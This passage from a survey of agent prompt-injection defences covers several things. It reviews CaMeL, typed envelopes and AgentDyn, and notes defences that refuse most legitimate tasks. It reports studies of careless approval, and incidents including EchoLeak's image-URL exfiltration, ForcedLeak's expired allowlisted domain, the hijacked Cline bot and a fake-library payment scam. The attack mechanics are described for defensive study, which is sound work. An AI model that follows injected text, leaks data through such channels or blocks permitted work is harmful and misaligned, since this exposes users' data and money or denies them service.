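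CaMeL has therefore been tested against these two attacks and AutoDojo's search, but apparently not against any published search by an attacker who knows its policies. The closest substitute is a test in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which applies CaMeL's approach to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent plans in advance, but the plan has to branch on what appears on the screen, so an attacker can try to make it take the wrong branch. The researchers added checks that compared different sources of information about the screen, then defeated them with manipulated screen content. One attack got past even their strongest check, which they had tuned for security even though this caused many false alarms. The harmful path was already in the plan, so the attacker didn't need to add anything to it.

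Designs that use a model to work out where data came from are easier to attack. *SafeFlow* (2026) relies partly on a language model to reconstruct how data moves between agents. In tests, attacks that hid the data's source, were split across agents, or disguised the tool and its target succeeded 20.9 to 24.5 percent of the time. Injections aimed at the model itself had a smaller effect, raising attack success from 12.7 to at most 15.4 percent.

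No adaptive test of FIDES or ToolFence appears to have been published. AgentLAB's attacks succeeded against ToolFence 20.1 to 38.3 percent of the time, depending on the agent model, even though an automated attacker had optimised them against a different model. Attacks optimised against the model that reviews ToolFence's missing permissions would probably succeed more often.

### What a decisive test would contain

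Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and optimises against the complete system. The attacker can't change how a correct check treats a particular call, so the optimisation should target what can still vary: the planner's choice among permitted calls, the model that writes the policy, the labels, and the user who approves exceptions. Researchers could use the weights of open-weight models to search for effective attack text, but with commercial models they would have to rely on repeated attempts, as a real attacker would.

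The test would also need many more attacks confined to permitted actions. Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 629 cases for the ToolFence paper and found that 524 required a tool that the user's task didn't need. Another 85 used the task's own tools with different arguments, such as another recipient, and the other 20 couldn't be classified this way. A policy that only leaves out unnecessary tools can therefore score well on most of the benchmark.

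For the meeting request, attacks that the policy allows could include hiding a colleague's invitation or writing a misleading event description. The scoring would have to ignore outcomes that an honest email could produce just as easily. Otherwise, a stranger whose honest meeting proposal ended up in the calendar would count as a successful attacker.

The agents should use strong models, because weak ones may fail at both the user's task and the attacker's. But strong models may also refuse so many injections that the check is rarely needed. Researchers can therefore also test the check with a planner that the attacker fully controls, much as Zhou and colleagues did with ELBA's subagents. In the ordinary runs, they should record how often the model proposes a harmful call and how often the code blocks it. They should also run every attack on the undefended agent. The test has to be large,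 because even if no attack succeeds, it takes about 300 independent scenarios to show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent.

Besides utility, the results should include how often the agent asks for approval, because a system can lower its attack success rate by leaving difficult decisions to the user. Xu and colleagues left every CapLite confirmation request unanswered, while Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion in their adaptive tests of Progent. Real users would approve some requests and not others, and an attacker who knew the system would write the injection with the approval prompt in mind.

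## Case studies of agents that must act on untrusted content

Most attacks on enforced checks try to add an action the user never requested. When an agent must act on what strangers write, a stranger can also try to distort the action the user did request. Jacob and colleagues built three such agents to test their version of typed envelopes, in which only numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list reach the planner. One agent buys products after reading their reviews, one schedules meetings by email, and one repairs software from bug reports.

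### Three agents and what their envelopes discard

The researchers built each agent with and without the envelope and attacked both versions with one fixed injection. In the table, each arrow points from the undefended agent to the defended one.

| Agent | Model and test | What reaches the planner | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o, 500 instructions | Median review scores and the number of reviews | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
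| Calendar | GPT-4o, 100 simulated pairs of people | Time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2, 180 bug reports | Categories, file numbers and line ranges | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Each instruction asks for a product with certain attributes at a certain price. Even specially trained models had a success rate of only 28.7 percent in the original WebShop experiments, which included no attacker. Here, the attacker is a reviewer who tries to keep the agent from buying a product by adding a false safety warning that tells it to leave the page. The attack succeeded against the undefended agent in 31.7 percent of the cases where the agent would otherwise have reliably chosen the product.

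The defended version reduces each review to its support and relevance scores, which omit details a shopper might want, such as that a jacket runs small or that the cheese arrives melted. The results show no harm from this loss, but WebShop is a poor test of it. The store originally had no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. An agent earns its score by matching the requested attributes and price, so one that ignored the reviews might do about as well.

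The calendar agent negotiates by email with an agent acting for another person. Each simulated calendar has 10 to 30 events with private descriptions. A run succeeds if the meeting ends up in a slot that is free in both calendars. In the attack, the other agent answers every email with a request for the user's whole calendar. The undefended agent leaked private details in 63 of the 100 threads. The defended planner gets only the slots the other person suggested.

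This envelope discards conditions and preferences, such as "Friday if nothing else works". The test doesn't penalise that, because it accepts any slot that suits both calendars. It also treats only the private descriptions as leaks, although someone who keeps turning down the proposed times could learn more of the user's free slots with every reply. Scheduling requires some of this disclosure, but a developer could limit the number of rounds.

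The bug-fixing agent has a more elaborate design. Its 180 reports come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The reader, a coding agent, reads the report and explores a copy of the project. It fills in an envelope with one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the suspected source of the bug. Another model, which never sees the report, uses the envelope to write three repair plans in ordinary language. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The planner then repairs a clean copy of the project, using the envelope and the chosen plan.

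The attack tries to make the agent create an unrelated file. The undefended agent created it for 178 of the 180 reports and the defended agent for none, but successful repairs fell by about a third, from 123 to 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the role of natural language in real bug reports. That seems right, because a line range can show the planner where the fault is, but not whether the program should return an empty list there or show an error message.

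They justify the 45 percent as comparable to what Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved on the full benchmark without a defence. That comparison is of little use to a developer who has GPT-5.2 and must choose between 68 and 45 percent. Designing the envelope also took considerable trial and error on a separate set of reports.

The calendar and bug-fixing results suggest that envelopes reduce an agent's usefulness only a little when the untrusted content mostly supplies a kind of fact the designer can foresee, as a scheduling email does. A bug report, however, partly defines the task, so discarding its text discards some of what the user wants done.

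### False values that pass the type check

The three zeros are expected, since an injected command never reaches the planner. But every attack relied on a command that the envelope could not carry. An attacker who knew the design would try to get a false value into the envelope instead. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their threat model and acknowledge that an attacker could cause the reader to fill the envelope with irrelevant information.

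The exclusion is awkward in the shopping test because the attacker only wants the agent to buy something else, and a low score could achieve that. Suppose a product has five reviews with support scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. If the attacker controls one of the favourable reviews and changes its score to 0, the median collapses:

$$\operatorname{median}(8,8,8,2,2)=8, \qquad \operatorname{median}(0,8,8,2,2)=2.$$

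A median can withstand a single false score when the reviews mostly agree. With scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, the same change would leave the median at 8. The median does badly when opinion is almost evenly divided, because one score can decide which side holds the middle position. In the first example, the mean would have fallen only from 5.6 to 4.0, although every false score moves the mean.

An injection may add little here, because the attacker could write a scathing review and get the same score of 0. This holds as long as the reader scores each review separately, so that an injection in one can't affect the others.

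With the bug-fixing agent, an injection could gain an attacker much more than a false bug report could. If a report blames the wrong file, an uncompromised reader that explores the code may notice the error. An injected reader can return whatever the attacker wants. For example, it could point to a correct login check and classify it as a permissions bug, which might lead the planner to weaken the check while trying to fix it. The planner can read the code and might see that nothing is wrong, but the experiment didn't test whether it would.

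The envelope also gives the attacker many values to choose from. In a project with 2,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, a single code region carries about 34 bits: 11 for the file, 20 for the two line numbers and 3 for the role. The whole envelope for the meeting request carried 6. Few of the possible code regions would be useful to an attacker, but the type check can't distinguish them from the rest.

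A fair test would have the attacker try to make the reader return a particular score or line number, and would record how often that worked and how often the planner's final action changed. It would also let the attacker lie in ordinary words, because the harm that injection adds is the difference between its results and those of ordinary lies. Until someone runs such a test, the zeros are good evidence that the envelope keeps commands out, but they don't measure how often false values get through.

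### Tasks whose next step appears during the run

The three agents know in advance what sort of information they will need. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) presents 60 tasks for which this isn't true. For example, a bank might respond to a large payment by asking for a one-time code that it has just emailed to the user, or a code repository might reject an update until the agent has downloaded somebody else's changes. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one instruction from a third party. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

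The tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and average 7.1 steps across about three applications. Combining them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 security cases, which use the same stock template as AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack, followed by the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
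| None | 53.3 / 37.8 | 51.7 / 20.6 | 71.7 / 0.9 |
| Progent | 6.7 / 1.7 | 25.0 / 1.6 | 16.7 / 0.2 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 1.1 | 28.3 / 0.2 |
| CaMeL | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried. It runs a fixed program, which has no branch for a request that the planner didn't foresee. A developer who knew that a bank asks for codes could tell the planner to expect that request, but could hardly do the same for every site and service.

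Although Progent can change its policy during a run, it still refused many legitimate actions. The three groups of tasks offer between 27 and 39 tools, and the model writing the policy often failed to permit the right ones. These mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better on these three models because it can accept some departures from its original plan, but it still depends on that plan.

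With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent lowered the task completion rate by 55 percentage points to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 1 percent of the time without it. This comparison understates Progent's benefit because newer models resist the stock attack template. When the researchers wrote their own attacks for these scenarios, the success rate against the undefended model rose to 3.0 percent, and a more determined attacker would probably do better.

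Li and colleagues consider training the more practical approach. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, completed 55.0 percent of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9.0 percent of the time. However, those attacks again used the fixed template, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues almost always beat the same defence.

Some of the refusals may also be sensible. The benchmark's helpful instructions include an email in which a friend supplies her shopping password and asks the user to buy her a light bulb. Another offers a large discount to anyone who enters their account email address on a web page. A careful assistant would ask the user before doing either. The researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask couldn't finish the automated test, but this removed the fallback that default deny usually relies on.

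Enforced checks don't have to cause such a large loss. ROPE, which lets the agent choose its calls as it goes, lost only 10 points on AgentDyn in its designers' own test. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from deciding too early which steps or tools a task will need.

The same problem arises in the running example if the stranger's email says that the user must follow a link to accept the invitation. The policy has no rule for opening links, so the code refuses to open it. Refusing is right if the link leads to a fake login page but wrong if it leads to an ordinary scheduling service. The agent can't tell which from the user's request, so it has to ask the user.

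### How carefully people approve actions

Commercial agents already rely heavily on asking users for permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that, in the products it examined, the only alternative was often a second language model that reviews each action, and users may have little control over it. The paper also warns that constant permission requests make people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

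Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent in August. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. To find out how often people catch an unsafe command, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

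Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic used this result to argue for making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, which would make people less careful. But low stakes don't easily explain why the same kind of tester did so much worse later in a session. The automated reviewer also makes errors. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the reviewer missed 17 percent, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

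In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 user reports about agents working with files. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

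Asking fewer questions might get people to think harder about each one. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those users presumably wanted a different approach rather than having spotted a danger, but they were at least reading the plans. However, users approve a plan before the agent has read the untrusted content, so plan approval can't help with a step that only emerges from that content, as in AgentDyn.

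Stopping to ask can even help an attacker. Ma and colleagues cite a study, ASPI, in which agents became much more susceptible to injection when they tried to clarify an ambiguous request.

### What a person can judge from the prompt

Even attentive users can't make good decisions from many approval prompts, because the prompts don't contain enough information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some just ask whether to allow an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

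Even a complete description of the next action may not be enough for a user to judge whether to approve it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note causes the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the instruction.

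To measure the benefit of better displays, researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
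| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing more information clearly helped. The benefit of the summary statement is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They reviewed only 12 requests, and half were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Someone facing hundreds of mostly harmless requests would probably do worse.

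The two fuller displays also depend on software that records what the agent has done and which data went into each file. Hossain and colleagues found that such a monitor, working by itself, detected 89.2 percent of violations. When they let it block actions, unsafe outcomes with one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. A developer who can track data well enough to warn the user can therefore often refuse the action in code. People are more useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the user wants to meet this stranger.

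If the confirmation prompt for the meeting request shows only "Add event: Friday, 15:00", the user can judge whether Friday is convenient but not whether the sender proposed it. Showing the relevant sentence of the email beside the slot would let most people catch a false value in a few seconds. The controller would have to copy that sentence directly from the stored email, because an injected reader could otherwise invent a matching one.

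Checking a software patch is much harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Having a person approve the bug-fixing agent's patches is therefore weak protection against a false line number, at least without good automated tests.

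### Harm through text alone

An injection can also do harm without any tool call, by changing what the agent tells its user. Narisetty and colleagues call a harmful statement a content failure and a harmful action an authorisation failure. The defences they compare deal only with actions. When an agent only answers a question, it usually makes no tool call that the code could refuse.

Passing an email summary to the user by opaque reference keeps the text away from the planner, but the user still sees whatever an injected reader wrote. Suppose a stranger's email claims that the user's bank account is blocked and gives a number to call. An honest summary would attribute the claim to the sender. An injected reader could drop the attribution and present the claim as the assistant's own warning, which the user has more reason to believe.

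Misleading replies accounted for almost half of the fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. Some evaluations leave such replies out, so a low attack success rate may not cover them. Users can't be expected to catch them, since Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

For narrow tasks, developers can keep injected text out of the reply by having code write it. The calendar agent's code could insert the time slot from the envelope into a fixed sentence, so the user would read "Added: Friday, 15:00". The slot could still be false, but the reply couldn't contain a phone number or a made-up warning.

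A summary can't work this way because the user wants the text itself. The application can at least remove links and remote images, and show the summary in a separate box with the sender's verified address. For the user, though, the box is another advisory label, and it will help only if people pay more attention to it than to approval prompts.

### When a reversible error is good enough

A developer might reply that the envelope and the policy have already prevented the worst outcomes, such as forwarding the inbox, and that the agent's useful work outweighs an occasional wrong slot or bad patch. Anthropic reasons similarly about its coding agent, which can edit files inside a project without review because version control lets the user inspect the changes later. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action.

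This is a good argument for some tasks. It requires that somebody notices the error in time, that undoing the action restores the earlier situation, and that the attacker can't profit in the meantime.

| Task | Possible error | Is the error acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an event without attendees | A false time | Usually, if the user checks it before the meeting |
| Writing a patch on a separate branch | A weakened security check | Yes, if tests and a competent reviewer can catch it before release |
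| Filling a shopping basket | A worse product | Yes, if the user chooses whether to buy |
| Buying the product | A worse product | Only if returns are easy and the price is low |
| Sending private information | The wrong recipient or content | No, because the recipient can't unlearn it |
| Making a large payment | The wrong account or amount | No, unless the bank can reliably reverse it |

The calendar row shows why "reversible" needs a deadline. The user can delete a false event at any time, but if it has already made them miss a meeting, deleting it won't undo that. Version control makes a bad patch easy to reverse, but someone must first notice that it is bad, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often didn't.

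Limiting the damage from each error also doesn't limit the total damage. Someone who can send unlimited emails can fill a calendar with false meetings, and a seller who lowers a rival's review scores may affect every shopper whose agent reads them. Each shopper makes a slightly worse purchase, which few would notice or bother to reverse, while the seller gets all the diverted sales.

Developers can extend the argument to more tasks by separating the reversible part from the final step. The shopping agent could fill the basket and leave the purchase to the user. The calendar agent could mark a stranger's meeting as tentative and show the original email beside it when the user next opens the calendar. Neither design needs to prompt the user at every step, so the user can give more attention to the purchase or the meeting.

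## Incidents and deployments

Indirect injection has also worked against commercial products, whose developers chose the tools and checks without a benchmark in mind. The table describes four cases. Three involve Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for office files and mail; Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that handle customer records; and Cline, a coding agent. The fourth involves a website that posed as documentation for a programming library.

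| Case | Where the text entered | What the agent could do | How harm could occur | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2025 | An email from anyone | Read the user's mail, files and chats | Private data left in an image address | None, according to Microsoft |
| Agentforce, 2025 | A public enquiry form | Read customer records | Private data left in an image address | None known |
| Cline, 2026 | The title of a public bug report | Run shell commands | An attacker could reach the credentials for publishing releases | People who installed an unauthorised release |
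| Fake library, 2026 | A web page that agents find by searching | Make payments, in a test | The agent paid the attacker | None known |

### EchoLeak: a leak without a forbidden tool call

Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant mail, files and chats and adding them to the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security firm Aim Labs exploited this in a demonstration called EchoLeak. They sent an email and relied on a later question to make Copilot retrieve it. The email covered several topics that employees often ask about, which made retrieval more likely. Its instructions got past Microsoft's injection detector because they addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

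The injected instructions made the model put an image in its answer, with private data in the image's URL. The user's browser requested the image automatically, sending the data out with the request. The attack didn't need a tool for sending mail, and the user didn't have to open the email or click a link.

Microsoft already enforced two checks to stop data leaking through Copilot's answers. Code removed links to outside sites, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser also applied a default-deny rule, loading images only from listed domains. However, one listed domain hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser sent the data to this permitted server, which passed it on to the attacker.

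A capability check on tool calls wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak by itself, because Copilot only retrieved documents and replied, as it was supposed to. Refusing to load any image whose address a model wrote would have stopped it, with little inconvenience to most users. FIDES's rule about permitted readers could also have blocked the leak, but only if the developer had known that the Teams service forwarded requests to outsiders.

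A typed envelope suits Copilot less well than it suits the calendar agent, because people ask Copilot open-ended questions about their mail. Giving each email its own reader would still have prevented the theft, since the reader that processed the injected email would have had no other documents to copy from. But this would also make it harder for Copilot to answer questions that depend on details from several documents.

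Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists no exploitation by attackers. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product the researchers attacked and doesn't imply that anyone lost data.

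The attack was also less novel than its discoverers suggested. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already demonstrated on a dozen products. He calls the conditions they share the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Blocking one route for sending data out leaves the other two conditions in place. In June 2026, Microsoft announced another command-injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

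### Salesforce and the expired domain

In September 2025, Noma Security described ForcedLeak, a similar attack on Agentforce. The injection entered through a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent read the injected text, looked up customer records and put them into an image address.

Salesforce's pages could load images only from domains on a trusted list. One of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. The check then permitted the request, as designed, and the data went to Noma's server. Salesforce later recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output.

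A default-deny rule prevents leaks only if the destinations it permits are safe. Each entry on the list names a domain, but the developers meant to trust whoever owned that domain when they added it. Someone therefore has to remove entries the product no longer needs and check that the remaining domains still belong to the right organisations. Checking ownership would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Microsoft still owned the service that forwarded the data.

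Both lists also checked only part of the address. Everything after the domain name can contain data, so an agent that may request any address on a permitted domain can send that domain anything it has read. CapLite's rule, which requires a web address to match one in the user's request, would be much stricter if developers applied it to images as well as tool calls. Neither address used to steal data could have matched, because each contained information the agent looked up after the user's request.

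The enquiry form already resembled a typed envelope, with separate fields for details such as name and email address, but its description field accepted long free text. The `notes` field in the meeting envelope has the same weakness. If the planner had received only an opaque reference to the description, it wouldn't have read the injection. It could still have used a product category from a fixed list to assign the enquiry to a sales team.

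### Coding agents with more authority than the task needs

Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports on GitHub. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that anyone could take over the bot by writing instructions in the title of a report. The bot could run shell commands, and its build environment shared a cache with the one that published releases, so an attacker could use the bot to reach the publishing credentials.

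About a week after Khan's disclosure, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline that installed another agent program, OpenClaw, without users' permission. It was downloaded about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it. Khan concluded that someone else had used the same weakness to obtain the credentials. Because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, the damage was small compared with what an attacker could have done with the same access.

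Either control would have stopped this attack at its first step. Sorting bug reports mostly requires choosing a category from a fixed list, so an envelope could have kept the title's text from the planner. A policy that allowed the bot only to add labels would have blocked the shell command. An envelope would limit this bot much less than it did the bug-fixing agent, because the bot doesn't have to understand a bug well enough to fix it.

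A coding agent that runs the project's own code is harder to contain. Mindgard's *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a demonstration in which hidden content in a project led to lasting code execution through Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Mindgard recommends limiting the agent's tools and requiring explicit approval before it runs code. Limiting the tools is more reliable because people often approve dangerous commands.

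The fake library was a real scam targeting coding agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a website that used search keywords to attract agents looking for a Python library. Hidden text and metadata claimed that the agent had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and then displayed a fake key.

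Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. It paid when running on four of the 26 models tested: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had instructed the agent to operate independently, which probably made payment more likely than in a product that asks the user before paying.

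A spending limit might not have stopped the payment: Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested in an interview with SC Media that the scammers had chosen a price low enough to fit within typical limits for agents. A policy derived from the user's request would have blocked the payment whatever the amount, because the user had asked for coding help and hadn't authorised a purchase. If the user had told the agent to buy any licence it needed, code would also have had to check that the seller was the library's real publisher.

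There is no evidence that an agent paid the scammers outside the test. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the amount on the page. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the site displayed the same offer to human developers. Zscaler says its test demonstrated measurable real-world impact, but that is an overstatement because the test payments were made in a sandbox.

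The same report covers a second scam, a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank with hidden text that called it the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted the claim in some tests, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison. Capability checks would not stop this attack because it needs no forbidden action, and a Boolean field for "official site" would pass the false answer to the planner. Code could prevent the mistake by comparing the site's domain with a known address.

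### What researchers have found on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched much more broadly in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, scanning 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources, based on scans for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

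Very few of these injections tried to steal anything. The table gives the main purposes, and an injection can have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Number of injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system or corrupting its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
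| Obtaining secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

Site operators wrote 80.6 percent of the prompt injections in the Common Crawl data, often to interfere with bots that copied their pages. About 87 percent of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection at that time.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs with plain text and 1.1 percent of runs with the page's HTML code. HTML can reveal that text is hidden, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the injection in 8 percent of their plain-text runs.

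About a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model, so better resistance doesn't explain all of the lower rate for HTML. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measured only changes to the summary, not how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, experiments, and attempts to influence search results or keep bots away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. The number Google classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, it is hard to tell whether this was a large increase in attacks or a few more people experimenting.

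In April 2026, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security firm Forcepoint, examined ten payloads. Two were meant to obtain money, in one case a $5,000 payment. One was meant to delete files, one to obtain a secret key, and one to send the agent to an administration page. The other five were meant to redirect visitors, change the model's answer or stop it from answering.

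Sewani concludes that attackers are already using injection, but doesn't show that any agent followed the instructions on these pages. Some of the examples also have more innocent explanations. The request for a key included an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Another page used a copyright claim to try to stop AI systems from answering questions about it. Sewani classes this as an attack, while Khodayari and colleagues count similar notices as attempts to protect content.

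The two reports also differ on what repeated wording means. Sewani takes shared templates as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of their much larger collection, but they don't consider this evidence of coordination. Their caution seems right, because website owners can copy a popular text from one another.

### Why these counts don't measure losses

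A count of injected pages leaves out how many agents read each page and what those agents could do. Suppose agents visit page $i$ a total of $v_i$ times. Let $a_i$ be the share of visits in which the agent has enough authority to do what the attacker wants, and let $p_i$ be the probability that such an agent obeys and completes the action. The expected number of harmful actions is

$$H = \sum_i v_i\,a_i\,p_i.$$

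The scans count the pages in this sum, and tests on selected models give rough estimates of $p_i$, but neither measures $v_i$ or $a_i$. If agents visit one page 100,000 times, can make payments in a tenth of those visits, and obey the page in 1 percent of that tenth, the page causes 100 payments, while a thousand pages that no agent visits cause none.

Failed attacks are also missing because the user usually has nothing to report when an agent ignores an injection, so we can't use public incidents to work out what share of attempts succeed. Successful attacks can go unnoticed too. Ravia notes that EchoLeak's email could make Copilot leave the email out of the answer's references, which would have made the theft harder to trace. Companies may also keep losses private.

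The scans miss entire routes of attack. They don't cover private email, and Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login. A website can also show an injection only to a particular agent and a harmless page to other visitors. The search phrases catch familiar wording in text, so they miss images and many disguised instructions. These phrases would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which the researchers wrote to look like advice for a person.

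Keyword searches can also produce false positives, because articles about injection contain the same keywords. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on injections with an advisory notice to AI agents not to follow the examples. A simple keyword search might count that page as an attack.

The counts are therefore good evidence that people plant injections on ordinary websites, but weak evidence of how much damage the injections do. Companies that operate agents could estimate the damage better by logging how often their agents encounter an injection, propose the requested action and complete it.

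### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Developers can now use some of these controls without building them from research code. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers have to add FIDES to an agent themselves, and by default it then prevents the planner from seeing results labelled as untrusted.

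The developer still has to label the data and set limits for the tools. Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. A malicious report causes the agent to read a file of secrets and try to post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, whose contents are labeled private, but blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public information.

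This protection depends on the label the developer gave the file. FIDES treats a tool's output as trusted and public if it has no label, so if the developer forgot to label the file tool's output, the agent could post the secrets without violating the policy. If the developer forgot to label the bug report, the report could influence tools that should accept only trusted input.

Microsoft acknowledges the problem and asks developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. A missing label would then usually block a legitimate action, which the developer would notice during testing. Under the current default, an agent with a missing label works normally until somebody attacks it.

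Even with correct labels, the limits have to cover each kind of harm. In Microsoft's example, the comment is blocked because of the private file. An injected comment with a phishing link and no private data would presumably get through unless the developer also prohibited untrusted input to the comment tool. FIDES can ask the user to approve a blocked call, so a careless user may let an attack through.

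### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

In August 2026, Cloudflare published a stricter design in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*. It is a reference architecture, which developers would have to implement before it protected anything. Each task starts with a fixed upper limit on what the agent may do, and code refuses every action outside it. A task with unclassified input starts with restricted permissions or doesn't start at all. FIDES does the opposite with unlabelled data.

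The design also removes permissions as the agent works. Suppose an agent compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. At the start, it is allowed to contact the payment company's support service. When it requests the protected report, code withholds the contents until every part of the system has removed its permission to contact support. If the agent then follows an instruction hidden in a ledger to send the accounts to support, both the tool check and the network block the request.

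The permission should be removed before the model receives the report because several calls may run in parallel. Otherwise, the model could use an old connection that is still open to send data before the new rule takes effect. The fence theorem depends on a similar order.

The agent sends the summary in something close to a typed envelope. A trusted program stores a result containing only a status and numerical totals, with no free text. The agent receives an opaque identifier for the result and can post it only to the finance team's channel, so it can't attach the account history.

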